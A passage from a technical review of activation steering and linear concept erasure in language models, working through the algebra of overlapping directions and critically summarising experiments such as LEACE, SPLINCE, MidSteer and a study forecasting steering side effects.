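When two vectors overlap, the second step partly undoes the first. In the cat example, the cat and happy projections start at 2.6 and 2.2. Setting the cat projection to 3.6 raises the happy projection to 2.8. Setting the happy projection back to 2.2 then lowers the cat projection to 3.24. In the opposite order, the cat projection ends at 3.6 and the happy projection at 2.8.

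They fix this by setting the activation's coefficients in the basis of the steering vectors. This amounts to reading with the exact probes b_i and writing with the vectors a_i, so changing one coefficient leaves the others fixed and the order of the changes no longer matters. They call this orthogonalisation, although the angles between the vectors they add do not change.

Ogasawara and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B Chat with vectors for five traits: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopia. The cosines between pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.87. The score for a trait is the model's preference, in logits, for the answer that shows it in two-choice questions. The table gives the standard deviation of one trait's score as the strength of the other varies, so lower numbers mean less interference:

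| Traits | Plain addition | Projections, measured trait set first | Projections, measured trait set last | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pairs with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Wealth, varying myopia (0.03) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Myopia, varying wealth (0.03) | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Setting coefficients caused much less interference than plain addition. Overlap between the vectors can't fully explain this, because the relative improvement was even larger for wealth and myopia, whose vectors are almost perpendicular. Some of the benefit probably comes from setting a value instead of adding a fixed amount.

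On these questions, the model's answers seem to have followed the measured trait's projection more closely than its coefficient. When that projection was set last, it stayed fixed while the coefficient still varied with the other trait, and the score hardly changed. When the coefficient was fixed and the projection varied, the score changed more than twice as much.

The results on generated text suggested the opposite. A judge model rated each trait from 0 to 10 as its strength went from −1 to +1, with the other trait held at −1 or +1. Across six ordered pairs of traits, setting projections changed the average rating by only 0.09 and 0.16 points, compared with 2.2 and 3.3 for setting coefficients and 1.9 and 2.8 for plain addition. Overlaps of 0.73 to 0.87 would have left between a quarter and a half of the effect even if the second step had partly undone the first, so something else must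 have gone wrong. The results on Qwen3 8B were also mixed, since plain addition gave a wider range of scores than setting coefficients (0.62 compared with 0.38) when the second trait was at +1.

The motivating application was a chatbot that is warm but not sycophantic. Without steering, the model chose the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and the warm one 61.5% of the time. Steering against sycophancy and towards warmth by plain addition lowered these rates to 51.5% and 30%. Setting coefficients gave the same sycophancy rate and a better warmth rate of 43%, though this was still lower than without steering. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some training examples show both traits, which would mix the traits in the vectors so that no change of coordinates could separate them.

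They also report 42% for a version that adds fixed amounts to the coefficients. This is algebraically identical to adding the original vectors, so its advantage over plain addition must come from some other difference, perhaps in the strengths used.

### Making the vectors perpendicular

The Gram–Schmidt procedure changes the vectors themselves. It keeps the first vector, subtracts from the second its component along the first, subtracts from the third its components along the first and the adjusted second, and rescales each result to length one.

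Making each vector orthogonal to the earlier ones turns the later vectors away from their original directions. If all pairs have a cosine of 0.8, the new second vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the original second vector, and the new third vector has a cosine of 0.54 with the original third. The result also depends on the order of the vectors. In the cat example, if the cat vector comes first, it stays the same and the happy vector becomes (0, 1). Adding the new happy vector leaves the cat projection unchanged but lowers the cat coefficient by 0.75, because the new vector lies along the happy probe. Adding the cat vector still raises the projection onto the original happy direction by 0.6.

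In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) applied the procedure to vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism in Qwen3.5-4B, which had pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87. When Deng added a single vector over 12 layers, the final activation had a cosine of about 0.65 with it. When Deng added all three, the cosines fell to between 0.38 and 0.43, a drop of 34% to 43%. The linear model doesn't support Deng's explanation that overlap between the vectors caused the drop. The sum of three unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 has a cosine of 0.93 with each of them, so they should mostly reinforce one another. At this steering strength, the model could no longer predict ordinary text, and non-linear effects in later layers are a more likely cause of the drop.

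An experiment with weaker steering agrees with the algebra much better. Deng gave the vectors strengths of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, kept the length of each attention output fixed, and measured the resulting change in later layers along three perpendicular axes, the first being the empathy vector. Without Gram–Schmidt, overlap should raise the component along the first axis from 0.12 to 0.12 + 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.216, or 1.8 times as much. Two layers after the last steered one, the measured components were 1.31 without Gram–Schmidt and 0.72 with it, also a ratio of 1.8.

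However, the model could still solve maths word problems without orthogonalisation. On 50 problems, its accuracy was 92% without steering, 98% with the full method, 92% when orthogonalisation was left out and 4% with plain addition. Adding the vectors to the whole layer output instead of the attention output also reduced accuracy to 4%. Deng concludes that controlling the activation's length and choosing where to add the vectors prevent the collapse, while orthogonalisation keeps the three concepts distinguishable. The sample is too small to tell whether the difference between 98% and 92% is due to chance, and Deng tested three other models only by reading their outputs.

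## What removing a direction does to the other coefficients

Adding a fixed vector changes every activation by the same amount. Ablation does not, because it first reads from the activation how much to remove. Replacing h by h − (a_i·h)a_i changes the readout for concept j by

−(a_i·h)(b_j·a_i)

and the projection onto a_j by −(a_i·h)G_ij. Both changes depend on h.

In the cat example, ablating the cat direction subtracts 2.6a_1 from a text with two units of cat and one of happy. It subtracts 0.6a_1 from a text with one unit of happy and no cat, although there is no cat content to remove, so the cat coefficient of that text ends at −0.6. If one sets the offset aside, ablation always leaves the latent coefficient at

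z_i′ = −Σ_{k≠i} z_k G_ik,

which is minus whatever the projection had picked up from the other concepts.

Under random mixing, this remainder is small, typically about 0.11 with fifty active concepts in 4,096 dimensions. Ablation therefore hardly moves the activation of a text that lacks the concept, and its side effects occur mainly in texts that contain it. Adding a vector of length 10, by contrast, moves every text's activation by 10. The remainder can be larger when concept directions overlap in a structured way. If ten active concepts each have a cosine of 0.3 with the removed direction, ablation lowers the absent concept's coefficient from 0 to −3.

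Ablating a direction a second time has no further effect, but ablating two overlapping directions in turn leaves a component along the first. In the example, removing the cat direction leaves (0, 0.8), and then removing the happy direction gives (−0.384, 0.288), which has a cat projection of −0.384. Bringing both projections to zero requires removing the whole plane that the two directions span.

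### Three removals compared

This kind of removal measures an amount with one vector and subtracts that amount along another. Ordinary ablation uses the concept direction a_i for both steps, which makes it an orthogonal projection. Another option is to measure with the exact probe b_i and subtract along the concept direction, giving h − (b_i·h)a_i. Swapping the two vectors gives h − (a_i·h)b_i. Both alternatives are oblique projections, meaning they move the activation onto a subspace at a slant instead of by the shortest route.

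| Removal | Activation | Latent coefficients (cat, happy) | Projections (cat, happy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | (2, 1) | (2.6, 2.2) |
| Orthogonal: subtract 2.6a_1 | (0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 1) | (0, 0.64) |
| Latent: subtract 2a_1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1.0) |
| Projection-preserving: subtract 2.6b_1 | (0, 2.75) | (−2.06, 3.44) | (0, 2.2) |

Orthogonal projection keeps the happy coefficient but lowers the happy projection from 2.2 to 0.64. Subtracting the latent component exactly undoes the addition of two units of cat, leaving the activation of a text with one unit of happy and no cat. That activation still has a cat projection of 0.6. The third removal leaves the happy projection unchanged, but it more than triples the happy coefficient and makes the cat coefficient strongly negative.

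When concept directions overlap, no method can preserve both the other latent coefficients and the projections onto the other directions. If the directions are independent and all the other latent coefficients stay fixed, the change in the activation must be some multiple c of a_i. The projection onto a_j then changes by cG_ij, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular or the activation doesn't change. Whether latent removal or ablation is better depends on how later layers read the activation, as with addition. Latent removal requires an exact probe, which is not always available, whereas ablation needs only the direction.

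### Representational independence

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define ideal erasure as setting one concept's strength to zero while every other strength stays the same. They measure strength by the cosine between an activation and a concept vector, and they acknowledge that practical procedures may change the other strengths too. In the cat example, no activation satisfies the definition exactly, because any vector perpendicular to the cat direction has a cosine of 0.8 or −0.8 with the happy direction, while the original activation has a cosine of 0.81. With more dimensions, there are more perpendicular directions to choose from.

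Research on refusal has used a related notion called representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing one does not change the other's influence at the edited layer or in later layers.

At the edited layer, perpendicular directions pass this test when influence is measured by projection, because the change is proportional to G_ij, which is zero for them. In later layers they can fail it. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(x + y − 1) from two perpendicular coordinates. When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. When x is removed (set to 0), the same change in y has no effect. A small cosine between two directions therefore doesn't show that either can be removed safely, so researchers have to test the removal in the model.

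### Removing what predicts a label

The three removals require known directions. Another approach starts from labelled examples and defines removal by how well a classifier can still predict the label afterwards. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) call a concept linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts its label better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. They prove this is equivalent to two simpler conditions: the average activation is the same for every value of the label, and every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

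One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, the classifier can therefore do no better than if every text had that activation, in which case it could only make a constant guess.

Many edits satisfy these conditions. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least in mean square:

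r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, and W is the matrix that whitens the activations. P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariances between activation and label. (If the covariance matrix of the activations has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of the inverses.)

For a single binary concept the formula simplifies. Let v be the difference in means and Σ_h the covariance of the activations. Then

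r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·v)] v, with w = Σ_h⁻¹v.

LEACE measures the concept with a filter and subtracts it along a pattern, as Haufe and colleagues use those terms. The filter has the same direction as the one from linear discriminant analysis.

To see why LEACE makes the smallest edit, let δ be the vector that an eraser subtracts from h. It must have the same covariance with the label as h does, or some covariance would remain. Since δ is a linear function of h, its covariance with the label equals its covariance with the best linear prediction of the label from h. The smallest quantity with a given covariance with that prediction is a multiple of the prediction's deviation from its average. This argument applies to each coordinate separately, so LEACE is optimal for every inner product, including the ordinary one.

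Projecting out v orthogonally also makes the class averages equal, but it moves the activations farther than LEACE does. If the cat and happy coefficients vary independently with variance 1, orthogonal projection around the mean moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 1.36, compared with 1 for LEACE.

### Correlated concepts

The linear model shows what LEACE does to the other concepts. Suppose the noise is negligible, the concept directions are independent, and the label is the latent coefficient z_1 itself. The filter w is then proportional to the exact probe b_1, however much the directions overlap. But the vector that LEACE subtracts contains every concept correlated with the label, and each coefficient becomes

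z_j′ = z_j − β_j(z_1 − z̄_1),

where z̄_1 is the average of z_1 and β_j is the slope from regressing z_j on z_1. The target's own slope is 1, so its coefficient moves to its average in every text. Every other concept loses the part of its coefficient that the target predicts.

Removing a concept with LEACE doesn't change the coefficients of concepts uncorrelated with it, even when their directions overlap. If the coefficients of cat and happy instead have equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 and means of 1, removing cat changes the coefficients of a text from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5). Across all texts, the variance of the happy coefficient falls by a quarter. The same would happen if the two directions were perpendicular.

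Some loss of this kind is unavoidable under the guardedness condition. If happiness kept its old coefficient, a linear probe could still be used to predict the original cat coefficient from it. Removing cats while keeping happy texts happy is a different goal, and it requires estimating the cat direction from data in which cats and happiness vary independently.

The guarantee also has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that ranking texts by a linear score can still help identify which ones have the concept, even when the average score is the same with and without it. Suppose the score is always 0 for texts without the concept, while for texts with it the score is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time. Both averages are 0, but if we pair a text of each kind, the one without the concept scores higher in two thirds of pairs. The paper also distinguishes this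 guarantee over the whole dataset from one that holds within each category of a task. The first could hold for gender, for example, even if gender were still predictable among biographies of nurses.

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method that trains a probe, projects out the probe vector and repeats. In the cat example, one round of INLP with the exact probe sets the cat coefficient to zero but raises the happy coefficient from 1 to 2.2. When they removed part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT, a small language model, LEACE took out 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP took out 360 and still left some of the information detectable.

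They then applied LEACE to every layer in turn, fitting each layer after editing the ones before it. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. With orthogonal removal and no correction for the mean, it rose to 3.24. Removing the same number of random directions did not change the loss. Using only the orthogonal method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part-of-speech information.

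The LEACE figure is probably an overestimate as well, because the edit also weakens whatever correlates with part of speech. In Pythia 6.9B, the loss after LEACE was 3.57, compared with 2.66 for predicting tokens from their overall frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than one that doesn't use context.

### The role of the mean

LEACE is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) because it acts on deviations from the mean μ, whereas ordinary ablation acts on deviations from zero. Suppose the projection onto a direction averages 11 in texts with a concept and 9 in texts without it. Ablation sets the projection to 0 in both, which moves the activations by about 10, while removal around the mean sets it to 10 and moves them by about 1. Either way, a linear classifier can no longer tell the two kinds of text apart, but projections near 0 may be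 unlike anything the later layers received in training.

Belrose and colleagues show that the constant that minimizes the mean squared change is μ − Lμ, where L is the linear part of the edit. Any other constant increases the mean squared change by its squared distance from μ − Lμ. With this correction, removing a concept sets its coefficient to its average instead of zero. If half the texts contain a concept with coefficient 1, every text ends with a coefficient of 0.5.

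### Protecting a chosen task

LEACE doesn't account for which correlated concepts a user wants to keep. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which removes a concept while keeping the covariance between the activation and a second, task-related label exactly the same. Among all edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the activations least. A solution exists unless the activation's covariances with the concept and with the task-related label point in the same direction after whitening.

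For one concept and one task, SPLINCE subtracts along the same vector as LEACE and differs only in how it computes the amount to subtract. The reading vector, which determines that amount, must be perpendicular to t, the covariance between the activation and the task label, so that the edit leaves t unchanged.

In the linear model one can work out what this does to the protected concept. Let z_1 be the coefficient to erase and z_2 the one to protect, both with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of ρ. LEACE leaves z_2 − ρz_1. SPLINCE leaves

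(z_2 − ρz_1) / (1 − ρ²).

SPLINCE restores the covariance by amplifying what remains after LEACE, without recovering what LEACE removed. The amplification factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 at 0.9. This fits Holstege and colleagues' acknowledgment that protecting the covariance can distort the activations.

They also prove that the difference disappears if one retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation. Any two projections that remove the same directions then lead to identical predictions, because an invertible linear map turns one set of edited activations into the other. In a language model the later weights are fixed, so the scale of the edited activations can affect the output.

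Their main language model experiment concerns gender and professions. Some professions suggest a gender by stereotype ("plumber") and others by definition ("waitress"). The researchers erased the stereotype score from the last layer of three Llama models and protected the factual score. Before the edit, one extra unit of stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0. After any of the three edits, the factor was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no influence. The factors for the factual score were:

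| Model | Unedited | Orthogonal removal | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

LEACE weakened the correlated factual information in all three models, as the linear model predicts. SPLINCE kept more of it than LEACE did, but in the two Llama 2 models the factual score had much more influence afterward than before, which is consistent with amplification rather than preservation. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where most steering takes place.

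### Ablation as a special case, and switching concepts

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary ablation along the difference in means is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero (μ = 0) and their covariance matrix is the identity (Σ_h = I). The filter w then equals v, and the formula for a single concept reduces to h − (v·h)v/|v|².

If the coefficients are uncorrelated with equal variances, and there are as many concepts as dimensions and no noise, the covariance of the activations can be a multiple of the identity only if the concept directions are perpendicular. Ablation is therefore the least disruptive removal exactly when projections and coefficients are the same. Real activations vary much more along some axes than others, so ablation is usually not optimal.

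The same framework covers switching, which aims to replace one concept with another. A common approach subtracts the projection onto the concept direction twice, which reflects the activation across the hyperplane orthogonal to that direction. Gaintseva and colleagues derive a whitened version called LEACE-Switch. Both methods reverse the concept in every text, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses.

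Their main method, MidSteer, works in one direction. Let c_1 and c_2 be the covariances of the activation with the labels "horse" and "motorcycle". MidSteer finds the smallest affine edit after which the covariance with "horse" equals c_2:

h′ = h + [w_1·(h − μ) / (w_1·c_1)] (c_2 − c_1), with w_1 = Σ_h⁻¹c_1.

The formula measures how much of the horse concept is in the activation, subtracts that amount along c_1, and adds the same amount along c_2. If the second label never varies, c_2 is zero and the formula reduces to LEACE.

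The experiments applied the methods to the outputs of every attention module in Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each concept appeared in the generated text. The steering strength multiplies the change to the activation, and its theoretical value is 2 for the two reversing methods and 1 for MidSteer.

| Method and strength | Horse prompts: horse / motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: horse / motorcycle | Cow prompts: cow |
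|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.8 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Reflection, 2 | 2.2 / 7.6 | 0.9 / 9.2 | 9.7 |
| LEACE-Switch, 2 | 3.9 / 6.0 | 3.6 / 6.3 | 9.8 |
| MidSteer, 1 | 9.7 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, 2 | 1.2 / 8.6 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 0.1 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 7.8 |

MidSteer did not affect motorcycle prompts, as intended. But at the strength for which the theorem holds, it had no visible effect on horse prompts either. It worked on them at strengths of 2 and above, where the edit no longer satisfies the constraint used to derive it.

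High strengths also harmed related concepts. When Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer to switch chihuahuas to muffins at strength 5, the dog rating on prompts about dogs fell from 9.7 to 3.7, and muffins appeared with a rating of 3.1. With LEACE-Switch at the same strength, the dog rating was 9.2. At strength 3, MidSteer had largely succeeded in making the switch, and the dog rating was still 9.5. A filter for chihuahuas probably also responds to other dogs, and MidSteer adds muffin in proportion to that response.

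For a more abstract pair, toxicity and helpfulness, MidSteer at strength 5 lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's average score on a toxicity classifier from 0.371 to 0.281 without affecting helpfulness. Reflection did not lower toxicity, and it badly damaged unrelated concepts. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, the toxicity score was 0.265 before steering and ranged from 0.245 to 0.284 across the five strengths of MidSteer, with no clear trend.

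The erasure experiments used a similar set-up, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. These are the results for erasing horses, with the range of ratings for five other concepts on their own prompts:

| Method and strength | Llama 2 7B: horse | Llama 2 7B: others | Qwen2.5-7B: horse | Qwen2.5-7B: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.6 | 8.4–8.7 | 8.7 | 8.4–8.7 |
| Ablation, 1 | 8.6 | 8.4–8.6 | 8.6 | 8.4–8.7 |
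| LEACE, 1 | 8.5 | 8.3–8.6 | 8.5 | 8.4–8.7 |
| Ablation, 3 | 1.5 | 1.4–3.4 | 3.6 | 3.9–5.1 |
| LEACE, 3 | 0.2 | 3.3–4.6 | 0.6 | 8.3–8.6 |

At strength 1, which is exact erasure, both models kept writing about horses almost as before. One plausible reason is that the edit covers only the attention outputs, while the word "horse" in the prompt also enters the residual stream through the lookup table, and the MLPs add to it. Strength 3 multiplies the reading's deviation from its reference point by −2, so a text with an above-average horse reading ends up with one far below average.

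At that strength, LEACE was far more selective than ablation in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama 2 7B, both methods badly degraded the other concepts. Dogs were harder to erase selectively from Qwen2.5-7B than horses. At strength 3, LEACE left the dog rating at 7.8. At strength 5, it lowered the dog rating to 0.6, but the other ratings fell to between 5.6 and 6.9.

### Does the fitted matrix matter?

LEACE differs from ordinary ablation in two ways, its covariance matrix and its treatment of the mean, so these comparisons do not reveal which of the two helps. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, separated the two for another kind of edit. A conceptor is a matrix that acts as a soft filter, fitted to the activations of texts that show a behaviour:

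C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where R is the covariance of those activations and α, the aperture, is a setting. To suppress the behaviour, one uses the complement I − C, which shrinks the directions along which the activations vary most. The full edit is

h′ = m + g(I − C)(h − m),

where m is the mean activation of the same texts and g is a gain. The control keeps m and g but leaves out C.

With α = 0.05 and g = 2, both taken from earlier work, the full edit multiplies a direction with variance λ by 2/(1 + α²λ). This factor was at least 1.66 in every direction for all 21 combinations of three models and seven behaviours. The edit therefore stretched activations away from m, even though it was built from a filter that shrinks them. The contribution of C was between 0.1% and 7.8% of the size of the control's change.

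Razdan and Balamurugan then compared 480 pairs of responses covering four behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. Including the matrix C changed the wording in 285 pairs. Its average effect on the behaviour being tested ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points on a 100-point scale across models and behaviours, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero. C therefore had no consistent effect on behaviour, although some intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate one.

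This result applies only to a setting where C was close to zero. At an aperture of 2, its contribution was between 53% and 130% of the control's change, and Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text at that aperture. The experiment is a good reason to include such a control when testing any fitted matrix, but it does not show that the covariance correction in LEACE is useless.

They also tested whether a newly trained probe could still detect the behaviour after an edit. The soft filter is invertible, so a new probe can compensate for it with different weights, and average accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Removing one direction with LEACE lowered it to 66.3%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Accuracy probably stayed above the 50% expected by chance because they fitted LEACE on only 120 examples and tested the probes on others. LEACE guarantees zero covariance on the data used for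 fitting, and 120 examples give only a rough estimate of the difference in means in a space with more than a thousand dimensions.

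## Side effects measured in language models

The algebra of adding and removing directions describes only the layer where the edit happens. People who steer a model mostly care about the text it writes, which also depends on later layers and the tokens already generated. The most systematic measurements of side effects on text are in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026). They steered three models towards and away from dozens of behaviours, one at a time, and measured how all the other behaviours changed.

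### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues chose 67 behaviours in seven groups, including coding, tutoring and safety. For each behaviour they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one calling for the behaviour and the other suppressing it. The steering vector was the difference in mean activations at the last prompt token, scaled to length one. They added it at one layer in each model (layer 16 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, 22 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B and 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B).

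The study counted a vector as validated if it moved the score for its own behaviour in the intended direction on at least one type of prompt and never moved it significantly in the wrong direction. Behaviours whose vectors failed this test stayed in the study as possible side effects.

For each vector, they looked for the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, over which the model still wrote normal text. The text could not be too repetitive, and its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, could be at most 20% above normal. The upper limits on strength were 0.8% to 6% of the typical activation length in Gemma 3 4B but 30% to 80% in Qwen2.5-7B, so effect sizes are comparable only within a model.

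The 96 test prompts included ambiguous requests, coding tasks, messages from angry customers and borderline harmful questions, because a behaviour can only change on prompts where it could appear. The models wrote four answers to each prompt at each of five strengths, with about 128,000 answers per model in total. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

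For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength, then averaged the slopes over prompts. These averages form the cross-effect matrix, whose entry M_ij is the effect of steering behaviour i on the score for behaviour j. They report each effect as the change over the vector's whole range of strengths, so an effect of 0.2 means the score rises by 0.2 between the strongest steering away from behaviour i and the strongest steering towards it.

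| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size of these | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance in the main pattern | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Pairs with opposite signs | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variance explained by cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variance explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |

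A typical vector had between 22 and 33 significant side effects. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The largest effect in that model was a 1.09-point increase in initiative, caused by a vector for explaining policies clearly. Rebuilding the matrix from each half of the prompts gave similar rankings of the effects, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.86.

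### Comparison with random mixing

If side effects came from random overlap between directions, they would be small and unrelated to meaning. Scores run from 1 to 4, so steering can change the score for its target behaviour by at most 3 points. In Gemma 3 4B, whose activations have 2,560 dimensions, a typical random overlap is about 0.02. If scores were proportional to readouts, a typical side effect would therefore be at most about 0.06 points, below the 0.10 or so that the experiment could reliably detect. The median significant effect in that model was more than three times this limit.

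Ong and colleagues also steered with random directions, which changed scores by only about 0.007 even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control used only six test cases and one random seed. It was also a weak test, because a direction drawn uniformly at random lies mostly along axes where activations hardly vary, and the later layers may respond less to changes along those axes. A random vector with the same covariance as the activations would have been a fairer comparison.

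The structure of the matrix is stronger evidence against random mixing. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of its variance in all three models. Vectors at one end of the pattern make answers more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation, and vectors at the other end make them terse. After adjustment for how easily each behaviour changes, the matrix has the equivalent of 4.6 to 4.9 independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled versions.

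Contamination of the steering vectors would produce a dominant pattern of this kind. Suppose each vector is its own concept direction plus some amount s_i of an elaboration direction u, so v_i = a_i + s_i u. Adding αv_i then changes the readout for concept j by

α b_j·a_i + α s_i (b_j·u).

The second term is the product of a number for the steered behaviour and a number for the affected one, and a matrix made only of such products has a single pattern. Contamination is plausible here because prompts that call for examples or thoroughness usually also call for longer answers. A vector's contribution to the main pattern correlated at 0.93 or 0.94 with how much it lengthened the answers.

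The judge's reaction to length does not fully explain the pattern. When Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that length predicts in unsteered text, the main pattern accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance in the rebuilt matrix. The pattern is also not built into the 67 definitions, since the main pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explained only 9% to 10% of their variance.

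Contamination may not fully explain the side effects either, because later layers could turn quite different vectors into a similar change in style. If a component shared by all the steering vectors caused the side effects, cosine similarity should predict them less well once that component is removed. Removing it lowered the explained variance from 19% to 3% in Qwen2.5-7B but raised it from 1% to 23% in Gemma 3 12B. Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects also lay mostly outside the main pattern.

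### Opposite effects in the two directions

Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A stricter test of both effects together confirmed this in all 39 such pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 testable pairs in Gemma 3 12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

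Cosine similarity, like any other symmetric measure of similarity, has the same value for v_i and v_j in either order, so it cannot predict such a pair correctly. Adjusting for some behaviours being easier to move would change the sizes of the predicted effects but not their signs.

These results are consistent with a linear model. In such a model, adding a_i changes the readout for concept j by b_j·a_i, while adding a_j changes the readout for concept i by b_i·a_j. These two changes can differ unless each probe equals its own concept's direction. For example, suppose thoroughness has the direction (1, 0) and disclosing uncertainty has the direction (0, 1), so the cosine between them is zero. Suppose also that later layers read these concepts with the probes (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), each of which has a dot product of 1 with its own concept's direction. Adding one unit of thoroughness then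 raises the readout for disclosing uncertainty by 0.5, while adding one unit of disclosing uncertainty lowers the readout for thoroughness by 0.5.

The layers between writing and reading can have the same effect. If they act approximately as a matrix W, a probe r_j at a later layer responds to a steering vector by

r_j·(Wv_i) = (Wᵀr_j)·v_i.

The later probe therefore behaves like the probe Wᵀr_j at the steered layer, and nothing makes that vector point along v_j.

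Contamination can also be asymmetric, since each steering vector has its own set of prompts. For example, prompts for thoroughness may elicit caveats, while prompts to admit uncertainty may elicit short answers. The opposite signs do rule out the simplest model, in which every direction is its own probe and later layers preserve inner products.

Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine similarity did badly. Averaging M_ij and M_ji gives the symmetric part of the matrix, which contains 59% to 65% of its total squared size. Self-effects inflate this share somewhat, but a good symmetric measure could still have explained much more than 23%. The best measure also differed between models, so nobody could have picked it without first measuring the side effects.

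Some researchers judge whether a new steering vector is safe by its cosine with the refusal direction. In all three models, the correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative and not significant, so a low cosine is poor evidence that a vector does not affect refusal.

### Forecasting side effects

To predict side effects without steering, Ong and colleagues used between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model. They trained a linear probe r_j for each behaviour to predict the judge's score from the activation at a layer four or five layers after the steered one. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast is then

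M̂_ij = r_j·(Wv_i),

apart from scale. It treats the steered behaviour as a vector that writes and the affected behaviour as a vector that reads, so the two directions of a pair can get different forecasts. It also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

For each steering vector, they computed the rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects without using that vector's measurements. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The average correlations were:

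| Forecast | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe on the real change in activation | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

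The forecast beat cosine similarity in all three models but remained far from the limit. Over all 67 behaviours, its correlations were lower, at 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27, and the probe without W did slightly better in Gemma 3 12B. Ong and colleagues disclose that they introduced their method for tuning W after an earlier version did worse than the probe without W in that model.

The main result is that the forecast predicted the sign correctly for 68% to 78% of the tenth of effects it ranked largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two methods in any of the three models. The forecast's advantage is therefore clearer for ranking side effects than for predicting their signs. Even so, its top tenth contained only 18% to 23% of the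 effects that were actually largest.

The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour explained only 5% to 15%. For example, if other steering vectors often change how many examples a model gives, a new one probably will too.

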